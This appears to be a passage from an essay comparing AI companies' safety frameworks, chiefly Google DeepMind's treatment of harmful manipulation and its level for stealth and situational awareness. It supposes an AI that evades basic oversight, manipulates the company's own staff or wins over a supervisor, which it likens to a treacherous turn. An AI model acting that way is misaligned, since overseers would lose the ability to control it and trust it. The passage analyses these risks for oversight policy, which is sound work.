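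Google DeepMind's framework classes harmful manipulation as misuse, so it mainly addresses people who use a model to manipulate others. It recommends relatively modest security for the model's weights because Google DeepMind expects such harm to develop slowly and society to have some defences. An AI that manipulated the company's own staff would fit better under a separate level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level if it understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a significant loss of human control. This definition closely fits the treacherous turn and could also cover an AI that wins over a supervisor, although it doesn't mention persuasion. The framework requires regular risk assessments for this level, including assessments of internal use. Neither company's framework has a threshold for how attached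 users become.
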